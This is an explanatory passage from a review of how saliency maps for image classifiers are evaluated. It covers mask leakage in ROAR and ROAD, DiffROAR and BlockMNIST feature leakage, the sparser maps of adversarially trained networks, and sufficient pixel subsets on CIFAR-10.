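*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies a more serious problem with ROAR. In its example, a network classifies images as "object on the left" or "object on the right". A perfect map marks the object, and ROAR replaces the object with a flat colour. The new network can still classify every image correctly from the position of the flat patch. Because accuracy doesn't drop, ROAR gives the perfect map the worst possible score.

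This is mask leakage: the choice of deleted pixels carries information about the class. To separate it from the information in the remaining pixels, Rong and colleagues use mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels were deleted, and $x'$ the altered image. The information that $x'$ and $M$ together give about the class can be added up in either order:

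$$I(C;x') + I(C;M\,|\,x') = I(C;M) + I(C;x'\,|\,M)$$

Moving one term to the other side gives

$$\underbrace{I(C;x')}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x'\,|\,M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M\,|\,x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

A deletion test should measure the feature information. The mitigator is the extra information the mask would give someone who already has the altered image. If the fill is easy to spot, the altered image already reveals the mask, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full.

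In the left-or-right task, the class is one bit of information. The mask alone determines it, so the mask information is 1 and the feature information is 0. With a flat fill, the mitigator is 0, so the outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, or perfect accuracy. If the fill matched the background so well that nobody could locate it, the mitigator would be 1 and the outcome 0. The new network would then have to guess, and the map would correctly get a good score.

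The identity concerns information, whereas ROAR measures accuracy, but the two are closely related. For two equally common classes, the best achievable accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{1 + I(C;x')}{2} \le \text{accuracy} \le H_2^{-1}\bigl(1 - I(C;x')\bigr)$$

where $H_2^{-1}$ turns the entropy of a yes-or-no variable back into the probability of its likelier value. Half a bit of information, for example, allows a best accuracy of between 75% and about 89%.

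### Classifying photographs from the mask alone

Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, to find out how much class information real masks contain. The input showed which pixels a method had selected but not their colours. They made the masks with Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and three noise-averaging variants of each. Accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, compared with about 85% for an ordinary ResNet-18 given the full photographs.

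They also trained a small network with three convolutional layers to find the deleted pixels in an altered photograph. It made almost no mistakes when the fill value was fixed. The mitigator must therefore be close to zero, so ROAR's accuracies on CIFAR-10 include nearly all the mask information.

The 80% figure shows that the shape would be enough to classify most photographs, but a network trained on the altered photographs may rely on it less, because the remaining pixels carry much of the same information.

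### A fill that is harder to spot

Rong and colleagues then replaced the fixed colour with a fill based on neighbouring pixels. Each deleted value is a weighted average of the eight values around it:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

The weights add up to 4/6 + 4/12 = 1. Direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones because they are closer. Suppose a deleted pixel lies beside the edge of a wing, and its direct neighbours have blue values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and its diagonal ones 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Its new value is 3.0/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.7. If some neighbours were also deleted, their values are unknown, and the software solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could learn to recognise values that fit the formula exactly.

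The new fill changes the results considerably. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies after deleting the pixels that Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad ranked highest:

| Pixels deleted | Fill | New network | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mean colour | 74.94% | 44.06% |
| 10% | Noisy neighbour average | 69.72% | 67.66% |
| 50% | Mean colour | 74.95% | 14.67% |
| 50% | Noisy neighbour average | 67.52% | 45.63% |

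The neighbour fill lowers the new network's accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, which is consistent with that network having used the shape of the mask. It raises the original network's accuracy because the photographs look more natural. The two networks' accuracies differ by only two points when 10% of the pixels are deleted, but still differ by 22 when 50% are deleted.

### Agreement between tests

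A researcher can also delete the lowest-scoring pixels first, and a good map should then keep accuracy high. With the mean-colour fill, the two deletion orders gave contradictory rankings. Among Integrated Gradients and its three variants, the SmoothGrad version ranked last when the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first, but ranked first when the lowest-scoring pixels were. With the neighbour fill, it ranked first in both orders.

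Rong and colleagues compared the rankings of all eight methods using Spearman correlation, and repeated the experiment on Food-101:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed fill | CIFAR-10, neighbour fill | Food-101, fixed fill | Food-101, neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
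| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Rong and colleagues skip retraining because it hardly changes the ranking once the neighbour fill is in place. They call the resulting test ROAD, for RemOve And Debias. Evaluating one method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

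The case for skipping retraining holds on both datasets. The agreement between deletion orders is much less reliable, because it disappears on Food-101 when the model isn't retrained, and ROAD doesn't retrain. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' accuracies were very close on Food-101, so small differences could change the ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement may be undesirable, because a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels but worse at finding important ones.

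Mask leakage may not fully explain the disagreement either. Rong and colleagues also tried a generative model, whose fills were even harder to detect, but on CIFAR-10 the agreement between orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The fills sometimes contained false details, such as new patterns on a dog's body, which may have affected the results.

The order of the methods also differs from ROAR's. Hooker and colleagues found that squared and variance maps did far better than ordinary SmoothGrad. But for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 with the neighbour fill, ordinary SmoothGrad ranks first and the variance version last. A method's rank on one dataset and fill is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another.

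### Explanations that encode the answer

Gradient maps leak the class by accident, but some explanation methods can learn to leak it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that jointly train a selector network, which chooses a few pixels, and a predictor network, which classifies the image from those pixels alone. One of them, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. One pixel of a digit can't contain enough evidence for that accuracy. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in the position of the pixel it chose.

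CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 1,024 pixel positions, so a selector could encode the class in the position of a single pixel, reserving one position for "airplane", another for "ship" and so on. Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best solution to the training problem if the image determines the class, there are no more classes than pixels, and training penalises every extra pixel selected. ROAR would not detect this code, because its new network could learn it too.

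Their remedy, EVAL-X, trains a single evaluating network on randomly masked images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being visible. The masks don't depend on the class, so the network can't learn to infer the class from the mask. In theory, it learns the correct class probabilities for any set of visible pixels. But on CIFAR-10, nearly all such masks would show between 450 and 575 pixels, so the network would almost never train on images with 90% of their pixels hidden.

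A map can also favour a class without using a code. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) considers maps made for one chosen class. Suppose a photograph contains evidence for both airplane and ship, and a network gives airplane a probability of 55%. The airplane map gives low scores to the pixels that suggest a ship. Keeping only the highest-scoring pixels removes the evidence for ship, so the airplane probability might rise to 80%.

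If a researcher makes the map for the correct label, the selected pixels can predict that label better than the whole photograph does, which inflates the map's score. Jethani and colleagues prove that making the map for the predicted label instead prevents this on average, but the selected pixels can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. They recommend maps that preserve the probabilities of all the classes. Their experiments used clinical images, biosignals and text, not CIFAR-10.

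The problem extends beyond shapes in images. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, built small datasets from logical rules such as AND and OR, so they knew which inputs determined each answer. They found that the order of the saliency scores could itself carry information about the class.

### Masks that do not depend on the class

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) avoid mask leakage by deleting the same regions from every image. They divide each photograph into 16 patches and delete one at a time, regardless of the map. The mask is independent of the class, so $I(C;M) = 0$. They first fine-tune the network with one random patch missing from half of the training photographs, so that it has been trained on images with missing patches before the test.

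The patches in each photograph are ranked twice, by the sum of the map's scores within each patch and by how far the logit falls when that patch is missing. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over all the photographs. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a version of Integrated Gradients scored highest among the methods that work on any network, at only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, reached 0.797.

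SmoothGrad made maps worse, as it had in ROAR. But the better methods worked better with signed scores than with absolute values, contrary to ROAR's result for squaring. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a score's sign matters more when little of the image is missing, and its size matters more when most of the image is missing.

The ranking of methods hardly changed with a different fill or another training run. But the test deletes only one patch at a time, so it misses evidence that appears in two patches. It also can't evaluate detail within a patch, which would be 8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR-10. With 64 patches on ImageNet, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare.

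### Blurred maps and current practice

The main recent objection to ROAR and ROAD is that blurring a map can improve its score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised version presented at a 2026 workshop) tested this by blurring maps before using them to delete pixels. Blurring uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it lowered accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD. The comparisons covered CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and birds (CUB-200), and some of the differences were small.

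In a two-pixel example, a map can lose all its information about the network and still get a better ROAR score. The label equals the first pixel, which is randomly 0 or 1, and the second pixel is unrelated to the label. The original map marks whichever pixel the network uses. A processing step replaces every map with one that marks the first pixel. The new map contains no information about the network, but deleting the pixel it marks removes all information about the label, so it gets the best possible ROAR score.

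Some of the improvement from blurring could be real. If a map is a noisy estimate of which region matters, averaging neighbouring scores can make it more accurate without adding information. But Song and colleagues also show that the shape of the deleted area matters even when no map is involved. On the bird photographs, a retrained network had 72.69% accuracy after deletion of a random 30% of the pixels, compared with 43.84% after deletion of one random rectangle of the same area.

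When scattered pixels are deleted, their surviving neighbours show much the same thing, while deleting a rectangle can remove a whole head or wing. This may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, whose masks delete whole objects, did so well in ROAR. Across the unblurred methods on CIFAR-10, the roughness of the masks alone accounted for 82% to 85% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Song and colleagues recommend reporting roughness alongside the scores, and do not advise abandoning either test.

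Researchers still differ in whether they correct for these problems. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) deletes pixels without retraining and calls this the standard protocol. It uses CIFAR-10 only to measure accuracy and runs the deletion test on 100 ImageNet classes. The deletion order is also unclear. The paper says that the most important pixels are deleted first, but it treats high remaining accuracy as a success, which would make sense only if the least important pixels were deleted first.

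*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) still treats leakage as an open problem for methods with a selector and a predictor. It replaces hidden inputs with random draws from each input's usual range of values, so that no single value reveals the mask. This worked in the paper's experiments, which mostly used tables of numbers, but in a photograph, a randomly coloured pixel in a blue sky would be easy to spot.

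## Do the largest gradients mark the useful pixels?

People who read gradient maps assume that pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. ROAR cast doubt on this because deleting the pixels with the largest gradients often reduced accuracy less than deleting random ones, but it did not directly compare the pixels with the largest and smallest gradients. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made that comparison on CIFAR-10, then built a dataset in which they knew which half of every image was useful.

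### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues rank the colour values of each image by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit. They make two altered datasets, one with only the top k% of the values and one with only the bottom k%, and set everything else to zero. A new network with the same architecture trains on each, and the score is the difference in test accuracy:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

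Suppose the new networks reach 60% accuracy from the tenth of the values with the largest gradients and 70% from the tenth with the smallest. The score is then −10 points, so the values with the smallest gradients were more useful. A random ranking scores zero on average.

The test ranks a pixel's red, green and blue values separately. At k = 10%, it keeps 307 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so a pixel can keep its blue value but lose the other two.

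An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 scored below zero whenever k was below 40%. An 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes gave the same result. But a small fully connected network scored above zero at every level of k on house numbers (SVHN), and a similar one did about as well as a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. With k at 20%, three other convolutional architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points.

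The results were much better for adversarially trained networks. At each training step, this method first looks for the small change $\delta$ to an image that raises the loss $L$ the most, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Bigr]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ usually applies to each colour value separately ($\ell_\infty$) or to the overall length of the change ($\ell_2$). Both kinds of adversarial training gave positive scores on CIFAR-10, and a larger $\epsilon$ gave higher scores. The three other architectures reached about 15 points with $\ell_\infty$ training.

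### BlockMNIST

DiffROAR can show that a ranking is poor, but not why. Shah and colleagues therefore made BlockMNIST, a dataset where each image is two 28-by-28 blocks stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, always contains the same kind of line pattern and carries no information about the class.

Networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks marked both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit.

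Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map of one image also marks places where other images have their useful evidence. A digit can appear in either half, so the network has to respond to digits in both. The gradient at the null block shows that drawing part of a digit there would change the logit, even though nothing there supports the current prediction.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained networks on BlockMNIST-Top, a version in which the digit is always in the upper block. On this data, the gradient maps of ordinary networks marked the digit and left the null block dark. These networks had learned to rely on the upper block, and their accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing, when the digit moved to the bottom.

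Leakage also occurred with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits together. Leftover randomness from before training is an unlikely cause, because gradients before and after training were uncorrelated in the four standard datasets. Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also marked the null block, so switching methods is not an easy fix.

Researchers were still trying to remove leakage in 2026. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) measured it with Integrated Gradients in a BlockMNIST network that was 99.17% accurate. Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images lowered the leakage score from 3.597 to 2.929 but also lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Editing the network with one cleaned image lowered leakage further, with comparable or higher accuracy.

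If CIFAR-10 networks behave the same way, the map of an airplane photograph could mark a patch of empty sky because wings appear there in other photographs. The network would then seem to rely on the sky. But the leakage experiments used only digits and artificial data, so leakage is only a hypothesis about why CIFAR-10 gradients score badly.

### The theorem and its ten-block example

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input has $d$ blocks, all with a little noise. Only one block, chosen at random from the first half, also contains the signal $y u^*$, where $u^*$ is a fixed pattern and the class $y$ is 1 or −1.

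The theorem covers networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLUs. At least one maximum-margin classifier of this kind, meaning one that separates the classes as much as possible for its total weight, has a gradient that has the same non-zero size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. Its gradient therefore shows where a signal can occur, but not where it occurs in a given input.

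In the ten-block example, each block is a single number and there is no noise. One of the first five numbers is 1 or −1 and the other nine are zero. Up to a constant factor, the classifier from the proof is

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(1+s) - \text{ReLU}(1-s), \qquad s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

If the third number of an input is 1, then $s = 1$ and the score is 2 − 0 = 2, which correctly indicates the positive class. The score depends only on the sum, so all five numbers have the same gradient. Adding 1 to any of them would raise the score to 3.

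For adversarial training, Shah and colleagues conjecture a classifier that checks each position separately. Again up to a constant factor, it is

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl[\text{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \text{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\bigr]$$

Numbers between −1/3 and 1/3 have no effect on $g$, so its gradient is zero at every position except the third:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
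| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of $f$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient of $g$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thresholds in $g$ also protect it from attack. If an attacker lowers each of the first five numbers by 0.35, $s$ falls to −0.75 and $f$ to −1.5, so $f$ changes its answer. In $g$, the third position contributes 0.95 and the other four contribute −0.05 each, so the score is 0.75 and the answer stays correct.

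However, the conjectured formula can't be exactly right. Shah and colleagues state it for attacks close to 0.5, but at 0.5 the same calculation gives −1.5. Their experiments still support the general pattern. Ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units gave all five positions equal weight, while networks trained against attacks of size 0.35 marked the correct one.

Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the problem in the example, because the input is zero at the four misleading positions, but not on BlockMNIST, where the null block contains bright lines. Integrated Gradients marked those lines.

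The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training always produces it. It also does not cover deep networks such as the ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

### How far to trust the negative score

DiffROAR retrains a network on images with visible gaps, so mask leakage could affect its score. If the bottom-ranked masks revealed more about the class than the top-ranked ones, the score could be negative even for a good map.

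Shah and colleagues argue that the choice of fill does not matter, because every image gets the same treatment and retraining accounts for the change. They got the same CIFAR-10 results after replacing the zeros with random noise. But a network may also spot noisy pixels, so this does not rule out mask leakage. Training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did for other maps, would be a more direct test.

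Running the test without retraining gives some reassurance, because the original network could not have learned from the masks. Adversarially trained ResNets again scored better than ordinary ones. The weakness of this version is that the fill is unfamiliar to the network. Fully connected networks had positive scores with both kinds of training.

Like ROAR, DiffROAR measures how useful the pixels are to a new network, not how much the original network used them. If the original relied on faint textures that are hard to learn from a tenth of the values, a faithful map would score badly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes both networks learn the same features.

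BlockMNIST avoids these problems because it involves no retraining and only the digit predicts the class. The gradient may still be a correct measure of sensitivity at the null block, and Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight. But they point out that people use maps to find the evidence in the image in front of them. The experiment is strong evidence against using gradient maps that way, though it doesn't show an error in the calculation.

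### Why adversarial training gives cleaner maps

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the gradients of adversarially trained networks match what people see in an image much better than those of ordinary networks do. They attribute this to adversarially trained networks using different features, and illustrate the difference with an artificial task. In this task, one input equals the class (1 or −1) with 95% probability, and many other inputs are almost pure noise, shifted very slightly towards the class.

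Each of the 10,000 weak inputs is shifted by 0.03 and has a standard deviation of 1, so one alone is nearly useless. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct more than 99.8% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore spreads its weights over all 10,000. But an attacker can reverse the average by moving every input by 0.06, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the one strong input instead. Accuracy drops to 95%, and the gradient map shows one point rather than thousands of faint ones.

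The type of attack matters too. If the attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$, the largest possible change in a linear score with weights $w$ is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w^T\delta = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

To resist the attack, a classifier must keep the sum of its absolute gradients small. Suppose a linear classifier, whose gradients are its weights, must produce a score of 1 from two inputs with values 1 and 0.5. Weights of (1, 0) use only the first input, and their absolute values sum to 1. Weights of (0.8, 0.4) give the same score, but the sum is 1.2. Keeping the sum small therefore favours gradients that are zero at most pixels.

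Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. The proof uses a close variant of adversarial training and lets the attack size shrink to zero as the data and the network grow. They also found that training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 against even very small attacks made its gradients sparser while barely affecting its accuracy. By a second measure, Hoyer sparsity, gradients became sparser with training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but not $\ell_2$ attacks.

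Sparsity alone does not explain why the maps look like objects. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, start from the idea that realistic photographs make up a tiny part of all possible images, called the data manifold. Making a wing slightly longer leads to another realistic photograph, but adding speckle does not. Split the gradient $g$ into a part $g_{\text{on}}$ that points towards other realistic images and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. For small random noise $u$ with off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$,

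$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g^T u_{\text{off}})^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g^T u)^2\bigr]} = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

The left side measures how strongly the network responds to unrealistic changes, and the right side measures how much of its map is unrealistic. A network that does not respond to speckle must therefore have little speckle in its map.

Robust training discourages sensitivity to realistic and unrealistic changes alike. The network needs some sensitivity to realistic changes to tell classes apart, but it can lose its sensitivity to unrealistic ones without becoming less accurate on real photographs. Srinivas and colleagues tested this with 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to estimate which changes are realistic. As they strengthened the robust training, sensitivity to unrealistic changes fell first,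 while sensitivity to realistic ones stayed roughly constant. With even stronger training, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

They also compared each map with the output of a generative model that shows how to make an image more typical of its class. The resemblance was greatest at intermediate strengths, so more robustness does not always produce a cleaner map.

This theory predicts that an ideal classifier's gradients mark whatever carries information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues note that in some datasets this can include the background. The colour labels in CIFAR-10-B show that CIFAR-10 backgrounds carry some of this information, so a clean and faithful airplane map could include sky.

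### What the training costs

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 98 CIFAR-10 models that defend against changes of up to 8 steps per colour value on the 0–255 scale. Their mean accuracy on unaltered images was 87.49%, on average 7.59 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

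The most robust model scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model in the comparison scored 99.5%. Weaker protection reduces accuracy less. Twenty models that defend against small $\ell_2$ changes were 3.5 points behind their ordinary counterparts. The newest robust models on the leaderboard Bunzel used date from 2024.

### Does cleaner mean more faithful?

In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) warned against judging these maps by eye, because Guided Backpropagation also makes sharp pictures. They tested loss gradients from CIFAR-10 networks by deleting either the most or the least important pixels and training new networks on the altered images. Stronger adversarial training generally improved the gradients' scores but made the original networks less accurate. The scores did not follow this pattern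 for the plain gradient of $\ell_2$-trained networks when the least important pixels were deleted. These tests have the same weakness as DiffROAR, since the new networks could learn from the masks.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* used ROAD, which makes deleted pixels harder to spot and does not retrain. These are its CIFAR-10 results for the plain gradient of a ResNet, with and without a layer that smooths the feature maps:

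| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Sparsity (Gini index) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| ROAD score (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser but only slightly more faithful by this measure. The ROAD score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.42 to 0.49. For the plain gradient, adversarial training alone brought no gain on Fashion-MNIST or on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. Comparing scores between networks is also imperfect, because a network that reacts less to altered pixels in general can get a different ROAD score even if its map is no better or worse.

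The maps did much better with human raters than on ROAD. In the same study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST networks. On a five-point scale, their agreement that a map made them trust the classification rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. Yet the adversarially trained networks misclassified about twice as many test images.

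Sparsity is a poor measure of faithfulness. Networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks got positive DiffROAR scores, although Lunk and colleagues found that such training did not increase Hoyer sparsity. The best evidence that adversarial training makes gradients more faithful still comes from BlockMNIST, where the maps stopped marking a block that could not have helped the network classify the image. On CIFAR-10, nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses, and a few scattered pixels can be enough to make even an adversarially trained network confident.

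The cleaner maps also come from a different network, one trained adversarially. They can't show why an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labeled an airplane as a ship, because the adversarially trained network may rely on other features and may not make the same mistake.

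## Confident predictions from five per cent of the pixels

A CIFAR-10 classifier can be 99% sure of its answer when it sees only about 25 of a photograph's 1,024 pixels, which look to a person like scattered coloured dots. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used a search to find such pixels in thousands of test photographs. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people, and they argue that these patterns are a real property of CIFAR-10. Their experiments leave little doubt that the pixels are enough for the network. It is much less clear that the pixels carry any information about airplanes or frogs, because the search chose them to support the network's answer.

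### Backward selection

The dots form a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the model's confidence above a threshold when all other pixels are masked. If $x_S$ is the photograph with only the pixels in $S$ visible, $f_c$ the probability of the predicted class and $\tau$ the threshold, the subset must satisfy

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

The search comes from Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, and works like this:

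1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, run the classifier and note the confidence.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss hurts the confidence least.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

Here is an invented example with four pixels and a threshold of 0.9:

| Step | Visible pixels | Confidence |
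|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D | 0.97 |
| Mask A | B, C, D | 0.98 |
| Mask C | B, D | 0.88 |
| Mask B | D | 0.93 |
| Mask D | None | 0.10 |

Restoring D brings the confidence back to 0.93, so D alone is the sufficient subset. The confidence had dropped below 0.9 when only B and D were left unmasked, and a search that stopped there would have returned three pixels instead of one. To avoid this, the procedure masks every pixel before it restores any.

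The subset is minimal in the sense that removing any single pixel drops the confidence below the threshold. The search also found no smaller sufficient subset, but it tries only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a smaller one may exist.

A researcher can also mask the first subset and search the remaining pixels for another. This distinguishes max(*a*, *b*) from min(*a*, *b*) when both inputs are 1, which Shapley values could not do. The procedure returns two subsets for max, {*a*} and {*b*}, because either input is enough, and the single subset {*a*, *b*} for min. The CIFAR-10 study looked for only one subset per photograph, so it doesn't show how many separate subsets of pixels would each have been enough.

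As with occlusion, the masked pixels need a fill value, and both studies use the dataset mean. In 2018, Carter and colleagues found that filling with zeros changed predictions more than filling with the mean, while filling with random values drawn from the data had about the same effect as the mean.

Masking one pixel at a time is expensive. The first round takes 1,024 runs of the classifier, the next 1,023, and so on, which adds up to

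$$1{,}024 + 1{,}023 + \dots + 1 = 524{,}800$$

Carter and colleagues report that the method takes 30 to 60 seconds per photograph on a graphics processor, so processing all 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs would take 500 to 1,000 hours for one network. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would need about 4 billion network runs.

For ImageNet they use a faster version that ranks pixels by a gradient. Let $M_i$ be 1 if pixel $i$ is masked and 0 if it is visible, and encode the mean colour as zero. The derivative of the confidence with respect to the mask is then

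$$\frac{\partial}{\partial M_i} f_c\bigl(x \odot (1-M)\bigr) = -x_i\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}$$

with the gradient on the right taken at the masked image and the product summed over the three colours. This is gradient times input with the sign reversed. The program masks the 100 pixels with the highest values, recomputes the gradient and repeats, so an ImageNet photograph takes 895 steps. The final subset is always sufficient, because the program checks the confidence while restoring pixels, but it may be larger than one from the slow search.

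On ImageNet, the fast version often removed the pixels with the highest saliency early, even though saliency maps are meant to show which pixels matter most. One likely reason is that a map of absolute values also marks pixels that count against the predicted class, and masking those raises the confidence.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Carter and colleagues trained five copies each of a 20-layer ResNet, an 18-layer ResNet and VGG-16. The 18-layer ResNet is much larger than the 20-layer one, with 11.2 million parameters against 0.27 million. They searched for sufficient subsets at a threshold of 99%. They also made a sparse version of every photograph by keeping the 51 pixels (5%) that backward selection masks last and setting the rest to the mean.

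| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test photographs with at least 99% confidence | 7,829 | 8,596 | 9,048 |
| Mean size of a sufficient subset | 2.36% | 2.53% | 2.18% |
| Accuracy on full photographs | 92.23% | 95.28% | 93.62% |
| Accuracy on the network's own 5% subsets | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
| New network, trained on those subsets | 92.50% | 94.97% | 92.56% |
| New network, trained on random 5% subsets | 50.05% | 51.20% | 53.80% |

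On average, the networks were 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident when shown the 51 pixels than when shown the whole photograph. The choice of pixels matters, because when the original networks saw a random 5% instead, their accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing.

Other networks misclassify most of these pixel subsets. Carter and colleagues took the subsets that one ResNet-18 classified with 94.8% accuracy and tested them on other networks trained on the same full photographs. A second ResNet-18, which differed from the first only in the randomness of its training, scored 25.8%. A ResNet-20 scored 29.2% and VGG-16 scored 27.5%.

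Carter and colleagues had already found poor transfer on handwritten digits in 2018. On MNIST, the subsets sufficient for a convolutional network were typically insufficient for a fully connected one, and vice versa. These subsets were easier to interpret than those on CIFAR-10, which show no recognisable parts. The convolutional network's subsets were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while the fully connected network's were spread over the whole digit. One group of subsets for the digit 4 consisted of parallel slanted lines, which occur in no other digit.

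An overconfident network might reach 99% confidence too easily, which would make the subsets artificially small. Carter and colleagues checked this with temperature scaling, which divides all ten logits by the same number so that the probabilities better match the accuracy. The mean subset grew to 2.94% for ResNet-20 and 3.54% for ResNet-18, which is still only 30 to 36 pixels. It grew to 8.26% for VGG-16, but little can be concluded from that average because only 23 photographs still reached 99% confidence.

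### What people see in the dots

To test whether people can make sense of the dots, Carter and colleagues asked four participants to classify 100 test photographs, ten per class, with most of the pixels masked. The networks had classified all of these correctly with at least 99% confidence.

| Pixels kept by backward selection | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

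The score for 5% subsets is far below the roughly 94% that people reach on complete photographs. Carter and colleagues presume that colour explains why it is still above the 10% expected from guessing. Blue pixels near the top, for example, may suggest sky and make airplane, ship or bird more likely. The score is at least compatible with this explanation, since the background's colour label alone would allow 23% accuracy in CIFAR-10-B.

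The test is small, and the participants were at a disadvantage. They saw no example photographs beforehand, whereas the new networks in the table above trained on 50,000 sparse images. People might do better with practice. The scores for 30% and 50% may also be a little high, since everyone saw the same photographs again with more pixels each time. The dots still don't look like an airplane, but the 19.2% score measures what people can do untrained, not how much information the pixels contain.

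### Size and location

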